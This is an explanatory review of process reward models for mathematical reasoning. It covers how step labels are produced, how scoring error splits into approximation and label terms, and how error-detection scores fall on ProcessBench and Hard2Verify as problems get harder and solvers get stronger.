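# Why step-level reward models misjudge stronger solvers and harder problems

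## How step-level reward models are trained and how their scores can be wrong

A process reward model (PRM) is a neural network that scores each step of a written solution for correctness or promise. Developers use PRMs to supervise large language models that solve mathematical problems one written step at a time. The model that writes the solutions is the solver, which research papers usually call the policy. That term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a language model that takes a problem and the steps so far and writes the next step.

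The simpler alternative to a PRM is an outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether the final answer was right. But a solution can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and on hard problems it often does. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to check model-written solutions that had reached the right answer. The checkers found mistakes in 3.5% of these solutions for GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and in 51.8% for Omni-MATH, which contains Olympiad-level problems.

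Process reward models (PRMs) score every step of a solution, but they catch far fewer errors when the problems are harder than those in their training data, when a stronger or just a different solver wrote the solution, or when the subject is unfamiliar. This is hard to explain partly because PRMs trained in different ways learn to predict different things, and the literature uses one name for all of them.

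### From a solution to a score

A process reward model (PRM) takes a problem and the steps written so far, and scores the latest step from 0 to 1. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write the score of step t as σ(f(x, s1…st)), where x is the problem, s1…st are the steps, f is the network and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Most PRMs start as ordinary language models. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) took mathematical models from Alibaba's Qwen series and replaced the part that predicts the next word with two small layers that produce a single number at the end of each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) kept the word-predicting part of an OpenAI model and trained it to predict one extra symbol after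 each step to indicate the step's correctness. Their PRM can score a whole solution in one pass through the network, so it takes little compute to run.

Training pulls a model's scores towards the labels. If y is a step's label and r its score, the usual penalty is the cross-entropy, −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]. For a step labelled 0, the penalty is about 0.1 if the score is 0.1 and about 1.6 if the score is 0.8. The penalty is therefore large when a confident score contradicts the label, even if the label is wrong.

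Some newer PRMs write a short check before giving a score. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues call these generative, and call PRMs that score in a single pass discriminative. Neither kind normally receives information about who wrote the solution or who will finish it. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) stress this omission because the chance of reaching a right answer from a given step depends on which model continues from there.

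To compare whole solutions, developers reduce the step scores to one number, and they do this in different ways. Suppose the three steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores to get 0.36, which is the probability, according to the PRM, that every step is right. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the minimum, 0.5. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) got its best results by using only the last step's score, 0.8. Using only the last score makes sense if it predicts the final result, but would discard most of the information if each score judged its own step separately.

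### What the scores are for

PRMs are most commonly used for best-of-N, where the solver writes N solutions to the same problem and the user keeps the one the PRM scores highest. Lightman and colleagues sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem and correctly answered 78.2% of a 500-problem test set drawn from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. A popular variant adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

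Step-by-step search uses the PRM earlier, to score unfinished solutions. In the beam search that Snell and colleagues describe, with a budget of 16 and a width of 4, for example, the solver writes 16 candidate first steps, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps the 4 with the highest scores. The solver then writes 4 possible next steps for each of these, which makes 16 candidates again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. A bad score does more damage here than in best-of-N, because a promising solution that the search drops at step two never gets finished.

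In reinforcement learning, the solver is trained to get high scores from the PRM. Uesato and colleagues had the solver write 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, continued from there to a final answer, and then trained the solver to imitate the results. Wang and colleagues instead gave the solver a reward at the end of every step, using a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. Their solver, the open model Mistral-7B, rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The same algorithm with an outcome reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step-level scores added about two points on each set. Reinforcement learning also changes the solver while the PRM stays the same. This is one kind of policy shift, which means any change in the solver, by replacement or further training, after the PRM's training data was collected.

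### What an exact checker does differently

Unlike a PRM, the checker in a proof assistant such as Lean cannot misjudge a step in this way. People or machines write proofs in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts a finished proof only if every inference follows from the definitions and axioms. The search for the proof may involve guesswork or complicated software, none of which needs to be trustworthy. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's internals, cites the computer scientist Adam Chlipala's statement of this property, called the de Bruijn criterion, which is that believing a proof requires relying only on the kernel. The kernel applies the same rules to a beginner's proof as to a superhuman machine's, and those rules are not learned from training data.

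The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement means what its author intended. It also recommends stricter procedures, including re-checking with several independently written kernels, for proofs that might be malicious, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs among these. The source of a proof therefore affects how much tampering to guard against, but not which inferences are valid.

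A learned scorer may be unnecessary when solutions are already in Lean. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) takes rewards for individual proof steps directly from the proof assistant and reports consistent gains on two theorem-proving benchmarks. However, its solvers write only Lean, without long reasoning in ordinary language, which is how language models write most mathematical solutions. For those solutions, exact checks usually cover only the end result. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the standard examples of exact checks, unit tests for code and reference answers for mathematics, and note that such rules need a known answer and seldom check the intermediate steps.

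To bring Lean's certainty to prose, *LeanPRM* (2026) labels an ordinary-language proof as correct if a Lean version of it compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the prose steps match the formal ones. The reviewing model can make mistakes, but it only checks the match, which is presumably easier than checking the mathematics. These labels are hard to reproduce from the prose alone. Four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 71.7 and 80.3 in exact step-label accuracy on the *LeanPRM* benchmark.

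### Where the labels come from

Everything a PRM knows about right and wrong steps comes from its labels, and developers have three main ways of getting them.

Human annotation is the oldest source of step labels. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something false, or if the solver could no longer reach the right answer without undoing it. Every step before the first major mistake was labelled "correct", and that step and every later one were labelled "incorrect". This produced 9,856 step labels. Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, the standard human-labelled dataset, with 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They trained their reward model only on the steps up to and including the first mistake. All the solutions came from a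 single solver, a version of GPT-4.

Human annotation is expensive, and on hard problems annotators are also unsure. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues gave annotators the reference solutions and assigned up to five people to each solution, but still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed.

Monte Carlo labels come from repeated trials instead of an annotator's judgment. Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate it, they cut a solution off after that step and have a language model, the completer, write N continuations from there. A program compares each final answer with the known one, and if K of them match, the estimate is K/N.

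The estimate can be turned into either a soft label, which is K/N, or a hard label, which is 1 if at least one continuation succeeded and 0 if none did. With eight continuations and two successes, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. If the completer's true chance of success from a step is q1, the soft label averages q1, while the hard label averages 1 − (1 − q1)^N, which is 0.94 for q1 = 0.3 and N = 8. Hard labels therefore measure something closer to whether the completer could ever succeed from that step, and they are more likely to be 1 as N grows. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step, which let them label about 440,000 solutions without human annotators, and they trained on the hard labels, mainly for convenience.

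Whichever version is used, a Monte Carlo label describes what happens after the step. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a PRM in the strict sense, which assesses whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will reach a correct answer. A network trained on Monte Carlo labels is therefore a value model. Snell and colleagues describe their own PRM's scores as estimates of future reward for their base solver. Monte Carlo labels are called noisy because a completer may recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one, so the label can differ from the step's actual correctness.

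The remaining method is to ask a language model whether the step is correct and record its answer as a judge label. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge every step of 860,000 solutions that they had also labelled by Monte Carlo. A judge assesses correctness directly. It also needs no reference answer, so *ScalePRM* (2025) can train PRMs on synthetic verification data without any ground truth and then use them as the reward in reinforcement learning. However, a judge label can be no better than the judge, which may still return a verdict on a proof it cannot follow.

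### How to measure error detection

Best-of-N accuracy is a poor measure of whether a PRM finds mistakes, because it depends heavily on the solver and gives full credit to a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer. *ProcessBench* tests error detection more directly. For each of 3,400 solutions by twelve solvers, the scorer must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. The test ignores everything after the first error because the correctness of later steps can be unclear. For example, if a solver writes x = 2 where x should be 3 and then does the algebra correctly with the 2, the later steps could be called right or wrong.

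The test measures two accuracies, the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer finds the exact first error and the share of sound solutions that it passes. The first-error F1 is their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). A scorer that locates 30% of first errors and passes 90% of sound solutions gets 2 × 30 × 90 / 120 = 45. The ordinary average would be 60, which overstates the performance of a scorer that misses most first errors. A scorer that passed every solution would have an ordinary average of 50 and an F1 of 0. A PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K had results similar to the first example on Omni-MATH, where it located 29.8% of the first errors and passed 86.1% of the sound solutions, for an F1 of 44.3.

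Some PRMs return a score but no verdict, so the tester has to choose a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. For these models, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on GSM8K, the easiest part of the benchmark, and applied it to all the other parts. Part of any fall in F1 on harder problems could therefore come from using a threshold that doesn't suit them.

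### Two ways of splitting the error

With the labels spelled out, it is possible to say precisely how a score can be wrong. Write r for the PRM's score of a step, and c for the step's true correctness, 1 or 0. Write l for the labelling method's expected value, that is, the average label the method would give the step if one ran it again and again. Then

r − c = (r − l) + (l − c).

The term r − l is the approximation error, the difference between the network's score and the average label its labelling method would produce. The term l − c is the label error, the difference between that average label and the truth. Chance variation in single labels (four successes out of eight one time, six the next) does not affect l, because l is an average, but it can make l harder to learn and so contribute to r − l.

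For soft Monte Carlo labels, l is q1, the completer's chance of success. Suppose a step is wrong (c = 0), the completer still recovers from it 70% of the time, and the PRM scores it 0.8. The total error is 0.8, of which 0.1 is approximation error and 0.7 is label error. More training data of the same kind, or a bigger network, could remove at most the 0.1. With hard labels and eight continuations, l would be almost exactly 1, so the label error would be about 1 and the approximation error about −0.2, meaning that the network's failure to fit its labels would have brought the score closer to the truth.

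Correctness is not the only thing one may want from a score. Someone who runs a search with a new solver may care more about that solver's chance of finishing correctly from the step, q2. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error against this target:

r − q2 = (r − q1) + (q1 − q2).

The approximation error is the same as before. The second term, the solver mismatch, is the difference between the two solvers' chances of success from the same step. If the new solver is weak and succeeds only 30% of the time, the score of 0.8 is too high by 0.5, of which 0.1 is approximation error and 0.4 is solver mismatch. If the new solver is stronger than the first, the mismatch is negative. The table compares these cases for the same step, with r = 0.8 and q1 = 0.7.

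| What the score should match | Total error | Approximation error | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, c = 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Label error, 0.7 |
| A weaker solver's chance, q2 = 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Solver mismatch, 0.4 |
| A stronger solver's chance, q2 = 0.95 | −0.15 | 0.1 | Solver mismatch, −0.25 |

How much a scoring error matters depends on how the score is used. Park and colleagues point out that best-of-N and beam search only need candidates ranked correctly, so a PRM that overrates every candidate but keeps their order does no harm in those methods. The score's actual value matters when someone uses it to decide how many solutions to sample. Two samples give a 96% chance of at least one right answer if the true success rate is 0.8, but only 51% if it is 0.3, in which case it takes nine samples to pass 95%.

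Both equations are identities that hold for any numbers, so they do not show which term grows when problems get harder or solvers get stronger. They also do not show how the approximation error depends on the solver. Changing the solver does not change whether a given step is correct, so solver mismatch is not a term in r − c. But a new solver writes different steps, in a different style and with different mistakes, and the network may reproduce the labels less accurately on those steps. A change of solver can therefore increase the approximation error even for a PRM with perfect human labels.

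### Five views of the decline

Researchers disagree about which of these terms makes the scores wrong, and by how much. Their positions partly overlap, and more than one could be right.

- On one view the automatic labels are at fault: Monte Carlo labelling credits wrong steps that happen to lead to right answers, and a PRM that learns such labels perfectly inherits their errors.
- Another view blames the learned scorer, which stays close to its labels on familiar material and drifts away from them on anything else, however good the labels were.
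- Some hold that a score is valid only for one solver, because a chance of success belongs to the completer that produced it and changes as soon as a different model carries on.
- Others think that checking a step requires reasoning, so that a network which must score a difficult step in a single pass has no room to do the work.
- Against all of these stands the view that step-level judgement transfers better than the critics say, for which the creators of PRM800K offered early evidence when their PRM beat its rivals on science and mathematics exams newer than its training data.

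## How far error detection falls on harder problems and stronger solvers

*ProcessBench*, from December 2024, is the usual benchmark for measuring the decline. Its solutions form four sets of increasing difficulty, with 400 for GSM8K and 1,000 each for MATH and the Olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues took the solutions from twelve open models in the Qwen and Llama series and chose them so that half of each set had the right final answer.

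Among solutions that reach the right answer, the share containing a wrong step rises with problem difficulty, from 3.5% on GSM8K to 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. It rises for every solver, and no solver has a much higher share than the rest, so the increase seems to come from the problems.

### The fall on ProcessBench

The table gives the first-error F1 of four scorers that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues tested. Skywork-PRM-7B is a PRM that the AI developer Skywork released in November 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from the same year, served as a critic model, which is a general language model prompted to check a solution in words.

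| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM (Monte Carlo labels) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K (human labels) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| o1-mini as critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

From the easiest set to the hardest, scores fall by 50 points for Skywork-PRM-7B, 24 for the PRM trained on human labels, and 11 for o1-mini. The first two score within three points of each other on the easiest set, so a good result on easy problems is a poor predictor of results on hard ones.

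Using the GSM8K threshold on every set accounts for only about two of the 50 points that Skywork-PRM-7B lost. When the testers picked the best threshold for each set separately, the model still scored 27.1 on OlympiadBench and 23.1 on Omni-MATH.

The two PRMs also declined in different ways from GSM8K to Omni-MATH. The one trained on human labels declined mostly on flawed solutions, where the share of first errors it located fell from 53% to 30%. Skywork-PRM-7B got much worse on both kinds of solution. The share of sound solutions it passed fell from 83% to 42%, and the share of first errors it located fell from 62% to 14%. Flawed Omni-MATH solutions have 8.6 steps on average, so picking a step at random would locate the first error about one time in nine, not much less often than Skywork-PRM-7B did.

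### Newer scorers on the same benchmark

Some newer PRMs show almost no decline from the easier to the harder problems in *ProcessBench*. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM that writes an analysis of each step before giving a verdict. Its F1 was 74.7 on GSM8K and 75.3 on Omni-MATH. In their comparison, GenPRM-7B, an earlier generative PRM, scored 73.7 and 73.8. But the better of two versions of R-PRM-7B, which also reasons in writing, fell from 80.7 to 60.1, so written reasoning doesn't guarantee that a PRM will do as well on harder problems.

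GPRM's F1 stayed steady because two changes offset each other. From the easiest set to the hardest, the share of first errors it located rose from 62.3% to 72.5%, while the share of sound solutions it passed fell from 93.4% to 78.3%. Unlike most PRMs, GPRM also reads the steps that come after the one it is judging. When Zhang, Jiao and colleagues withheld those later steps from a smaller version, its average F1 dropped from 72.3 to 56.3. They attribute the drop to detours, which can look like mistakes until later steps make use of them. Reading the later steps adds little computation when the solution is already complete. In a step-by-step search, though, the solver has to finish every candidate before GPRM can score it, which raised the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) by 72% in their test.

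Critic models have improved as well. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* that Llama-3.3-70B's error-detection score fell from 80.3 on GSM8K to 43.6 on Omni-MATH. The score of Qwen3-8B, a slightly newer model about a ninth of the size, fell only from 69.7 to 62.1.

PRMs that score in a single pass are still competitive, however. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several newly trained PRMs with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a family that Alibaba released in 2025, and the older family had the best overall *ProcessBench* result. Its performance on harder problems is therefore still relevant.

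### Olympiad proofs by frontier models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested scorers on the work of much stronger solvers. Its 80 problems came from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem. Removing unusable responses left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps.

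Grading took an average of 90 minutes per solution, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators labelled 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong. They counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake or cited a theorem whose conditions the solver had not met. Most of the problems were open-ended, so knowing the answer was little help to a scorer. The accuracies Pandit and colleagues report imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were sound throughout.

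Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which had the best *ProcessBench* result of any PRM at the time, fell from an F1 of 78.3 there to 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. It located the first error in 23 of 82 flawed solutions (28%) and passed 10 of 18 sound ones (56%). The team had set aside the other 100 solutions to choose the PRMs' thresholds. With so few sound solutions, the exact score is uncertain, but the drop from 78.3 would still be very large if the PRM had passed three more of them (an F1 of about 40) or three fewer (about 33).

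The same PRM was better at detecting that a solution had a flaw than at locating it. It flagged at least one step in 78% of the flawed solutions, but also in 44% of the sound ones.

### Why weak critics look accurate on sound steps

*Hard2Verify* labels every step, including those after the first error, so it can measure how often a scorer passes sound steps and how often it flags wrong ones.

| Scorer | Sound steps passed | Wrong steps flagged |
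|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% |

Weaker critics flag a much smaller share of the wrong steps than stronger critics do, but tend to pass a slightly larger share of the sound ones. The weak critics pass nearly every step, so they are right about nearly all the sound steps. Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 of 58.0 on *ProcessBench* but only 2.5 on *Hard2Verify*, where it located the first error in 2 of 158 flawed solutions.

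Pandit and colleagues observe that critics rank roughly in order of their ability to solve very hard problems, and suggest that a critic may need some minimum of that ability to check such solutions. Presumably a model that can't follow an argument finds no specific objection and passes the step by default. In one solution to a problem from an IMO shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then stated it in general. Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model from ByteDance, passed that step without mentioning that the general case was unproven.

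Some of this leniency can be adjusted. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues found that, with a plain prompt, Qwen3-8B located 12.8% of the first errors on *Hard2Verify* and passed 94.0% of the sound solutions. When told to be more critical, it located 18.0% and passed 78.6%. The researchers then altered the model's internal activity just before it wrote each paragraph of its check, in a direction they had found to make rejection more likely. It then located 21.5% of first errors and passed about 76% of sound solutions. The same method raised the share of first errors located by FARE-20B, a larger model specially trained as an evaluator, from 28.5% to 37.3%. Both models still missed or misplaced most first errors, so leniency is probably not the main obstacle for them.

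Not every PRM errs on the lenient side. On *Hard2Verify*, Skywork-PRM-7B flagged 48% of the correct steps but only 26% of the wrong ones.

### Separating the problem from the solver

These benchmarks were not designed to separate the possible causes. In *ProcessBench*, the solvers get stronger as the problems get harder. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues left four of the twelve solvers out of the two Olympiad-level sets because of their low accuracy. Those four had written 96 of the 207 flawed GSM8K solutions. A scorer may therefore do worse on Omni-MATH because the mathematics is harder or because the clumsiest mistakes are absent.

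Comparing *ProcessBench* with *Hard2Verify* doesn't help, because they differ in even more ways. *Hard2Verify* has harder problems and stronger solvers, but its solutions are also mostly proofs and its grading is stricter.

One comparison in *Hard2Verify* comes closer to isolating the effect of the solver. Pandit and colleagues gave three models the same 80 problems, and although they later removed about a sixth of the solutions, the remaining problems are nearly the same for each model. They then had each model critique its own solutions and those of the other two. All three caught errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, which had 4 fully sound solutions out of 72.

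The ordering doesn't follow solver strength exactly, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch even though GPT-5 produced sound solutions more often. The grading rules may also exaggerate the differences. If a long solution goes wrong early, every step that depends on the mistake counts as wrong, and a critic that spots the mistake can get credit for flagging all of those steps. This comparison used only critics, so it is weaker evidence about PRMs.

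Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated difficulty from solver strength on a larger scale. They had 15 models each write 64 solutions to each of 2,347 math problems, and measured a problem's difficulty by the average share of right answers across the models. Each model then acted as a critic, giving one verdict on each whole solution in a sample drawn from all 15 models. Where possible, half the sampled solutions were right and half were wrong.

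The harder the problem, the more often critics rejected solutions with the right answer, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. The critics tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the solution's, so a mistake in their own answer can lead them to reject a right one. On hard problems, 39.1% of the mistaken rejections contained this kind of error, according to a language model that reviewed the checks.

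Solver strength mainly affected how well wrong solutions were judged. To keep the problems constant, Zhou, Xu and colleagues used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak solvers' solutions often contain contradictions or other obvious errors. When a strong solver misses a case, the rest of its solution tends to be consistent with the omission, which makes the error hard to spot.

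If PRMs behave like these critics, they should raise more false alarms on harder problems and miss more errors from stronger solvers. Both effects would then contribute to the falling F1 scores on *ProcessBench*. Skywork-PRM-7B got worse on both sound and flawed solutions, which fits this account but can't confirm it.

Using the final answer as the standard of correctness also means that a critic is marked wrong for rejecting a solution with a real flaw if the solution happened to reach the right answer. Such flawed solutions are common on hard problems. Some of what Zhou, Xu and colleagues count as false alarms on these problems may therefore be correct objections, and the true effect of difficulty on sound solutions could be smaller than they report.

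### What length does by itself

Harder problems also tend to need longer solutions. In *ProcessBench*, error-free solutions have 5.1 steps on average for GSM8K and 7.4 for Omni-MATH. The share of flawed solutions with ten or more steps rises from 3.4% to 29.2%.

A scorer passes a sound solution only if it passes every step. If it passes each sound step with probability p, and its mistakes on different steps are independent, it passes a sound solution of n steps with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.97, it passes 74% of sound ten-step solutions (0.97¹⁰) and 40% of sound thirty-step ones (0.97³⁰), even though the individual steps are no harder to judge.

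Length also makes first errors harder to locate. If the first error is at step k, the scorer has to pass the k − 1 steps before it and then flag step k. With p still 0.97, a scorer that flags 60% of wrong steps has a 0.97² × 0.6 = 56% chance of locating a first error at step 3 and a 0.97⁹ × 0.6 = 46% chance of locating one at step 10.

On *ProcessBench*, length can explain only a small part of the decline. The PRM trained on human labels passed 95.3% of the sound GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps, so its p was about 0.991. At the same p, it would have passed 93% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, which average 7.4 steps, but it passed about 86%. For Skywork-PRM-7B, the same calculation predicts a fall from 83% to 76%, but the actual figure was 42%. These estimates are rough because they use average lengths, but the gap is too wide for the extra steps to explain.

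Assuming that mistakes are independent probably makes length look more harmful than it is. Solutions in *Hard2Verify* average about nine steps. GPT-5 passed 94.4% of sound steps, so with independent mistakes it should have passed about 59% of nine-step sound solutions, but it passed 86%. The same calculation predicts 37% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which passed 56%. False alarms apparently cluster in certain solutions. One reason could be that they are more common on the sound steps of flawed solutions, which count towards the step-level rate but not the share of sound solutions passed.

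A more direct test would measure accuracy on solutions of different lengths to equally hard problems. The main results of *ProcessBench* and *Hard2Verify* don't separate length from difficulty in this way, but other work offers some indirect evidence. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues argue in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) that proofs get harder to check as they get longer, partly because language models perform worse on long inputs. To address this, they have a model rewrite the proof as short blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check the blocks one at a time.

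They compared this method with checking the whole proof at once, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. On *Hard2Verify*, each method found about 90% of the wrong steps when a step counted as flagged if any of eight runs flagged it. This is more than GPT-5 found in a single run, but combining runs this way also accumulates the false alarms from all eight.

The team then tested both methods on 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that the papers' writers had later acknowledged. The block method found more errors than the whole-proof check, though after eight runs both still missed roughly 40%. This advantage appeared on the longer texts, as one would expect if length were part of the problem. But research papers also contain harder mathematics than Olympiad solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate length either.

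Barkallah and colleagues last tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, on 16 proofs from First Proof, a project in which AI systems attempt problems from mathematicians' current research and experts referee the results. The referees had found 24 errors in these proofs. A single check of the whole proof found 54% of them, and a single block-by-block check found 66%. In both cases, about a quarter of the model's objections matched nothing in the referees' reports. The difference between the two methods is only about three errors because the set contains so few.

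## The view that automatic labels are at fault

Researchers who blame Monte Carlo labels think that a completer's success becomes a worse guide to a step's correctness as problems get harder.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solver correctly factors 10101 as 3 × 7 × 481 but then treats 481 as prime and answers 484. In fact 481 = 13 × 37, so the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40. If a completer takes over just after the false claim and builds on it, it answers 484 and the continuation counts as a failure. If the completer instead checks whether 481 is prime, it can find the two factors and answer 40, and the false step gets credit. Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness should not depend on which completer continues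 from it.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues raised two objections to Monte Carlo labels in *ProcessBench*. The labels depend heavily on the model that generated the solutions, so a PRM trained on them may not recognise other models' errors. Language models also often reach right answers through wrong steps, and they do this much more on hard problems, so more of the labels on those problems should be wrong.

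### The arithmetic of eight continuations

A hard label is positive if any continuation succeeds, so with eight continuations the probability of a positive label is 1 − (1 − q)⁸, where q is the completer's chance of success on each continuation.

Suppose the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time. All eight continuations then fail with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43, so the wrong step is labeled correct 57% of the time. With a stronger completer that recovers 40% of the time, this rises to 98%. Correct steps can also be mislabeled when the problem is too hard for the completer. If it succeeds from a correct step only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail, and the step is labeled wrong, with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.66.

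Running more continuations reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

| Type of mistake | Completer's success rate | 4 continuations | 8 continuations | 16 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step passes | 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| Wrong step passes | 40% | 87% | 98% | over 99% |
| Correct step fails | 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |

Wang and colleagues saw part of this trade-off when they checked their labels by hand on 160 steps from GSM8K. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step, 86% of the hard labels were right. Accuracy fell as they added more continuations, because more wrong steps were labeled correct. This makes sense for easy problems, where a good completer rarely fails from a correct step, so extra continuations remove few false alarms.

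A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem either. If a step needed at least two successes out of eight, the wrong step with 10% recovery would pass 19% of the time instead of 57%, but the correct step with 5% success would be rejected 94% of the time. No threshold can reliably reject a wrong step with 40% recovery while accepting a correct step with 5% success. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 and found that their PRMs got worse as the threshold rose, both at best-of-N and on *ProcessBench*.

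The mistakes also add up over a solution. Suppose three correct steps come before the first wrong one. The labels put the error in the right place only if each of the three correct steps gets at least one success and the wrong step gets none. Three cases show how much this depends on the completer:

- On an easy problem, a strong completer almost always succeeds from the correct steps but also recovers from the wrong one 40% of the time. The labels locate the error about 2% of the time.
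- On a very hard problem, a weak completer succeeds from the correct steps 5% of the time and never recovers from the wrong one. The labels locate the error about 4% of the time.
- If the completer succeeds from the correct steps half the time and recovers from the wrong one 5% of the time, the labels locate the error about 66% of the time.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that Monte Carlo labels are most accurate when the completer's ability suits the difficulty of the problem.

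### How often the labels are wrong

To measure the noise, Ding and colleagues had four open models label the *ProcessBench* solutions, which already had human labels. They used two Llama and two Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote eight continuations from each step, and the first step from which none reached the right answer was labelled as the error. Each model also attempted every problem 16 times from scratch, and the team called its share of right answers its self-confidence on that problem.

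All four completers produced false alarms, labelling an error before the real one, mainly on problems they rarely solved. The more capable Qwen model made the opposite mistake, labelling the error too late or missing it altogether, most often on problems it usually solved, while the Llama model made it more evenly across problems. This roughly matches the arithmetic. On problems a completer usually solved, its labels tended to fall only slightly after the true error. Ding and colleagues think this is because the completer can repair the first mistake but fails once several have accumulated.

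Overall, the labels put the first error in the wrong place for 56.2% of the solutions with Llama-3.1-8B as the completer and for 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This is probably the strongest evidence for blaming the labels. They were wrong this often even though the completers' answers were checked against the known ones, which a PRM never sees, and a PRM that reproduced the labels perfectly would be wrong just as often.

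However, real training data probably contains less noise. These percentages count a label that is one step late as wrong, and 2,000 of the 3,400 *ProcessBench* solutions are for Olympiad-level problems. PRM training sets usually contain easier problems, and Ding and colleagues built theirs from MATH. Their denoising method, which favours problems that the completer usually solves, reduced the share of wrong labels to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen. More noise may have remained for Qwen because many of its mistakes were on problems it could solve, and such a filter keeps those problems.

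Ding and colleagues' method doesn't remove errors in solutions with right answers. They accepted every step of such a solution as correct if the completer usually solved the problem, because checking a ten-step solution would take 80 continuations. They acknowledge that this lets some flawed solutions through.

Zhang and colleagues collected both Monte Carlo and judge labels for a training set of 860,000 solutions. The two kinds of label agreed on the location of the first error, or on its absence, for only about 40% of the solutions. The judge makes mistakes too, so the roughly 60% disagreement rate is not an estimate of Monte Carlo noise, but the two kinds of label can't both be good measures of correctness.

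### How much of the noise comes from self-correction

Xie and colleagues compared Monte Carlo step labels from seven completers with human labels on part of the PRM800K test set. Depending on the completer, 61.0% to 66.5% of the labels matched the human ones. Among the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, accuracy increased only slightly with size, from 61.0% at 7 and 14 billion parameters to 63.1% at 32 billion. All seven completers were well below the 86% accuracy that Wang and colleagues found on GSM8K. PRM800K uses the harder MATH problems, so the gap is consistent with label noise increasing with difficulty, but the two studies also used different completers and chose steps differently.

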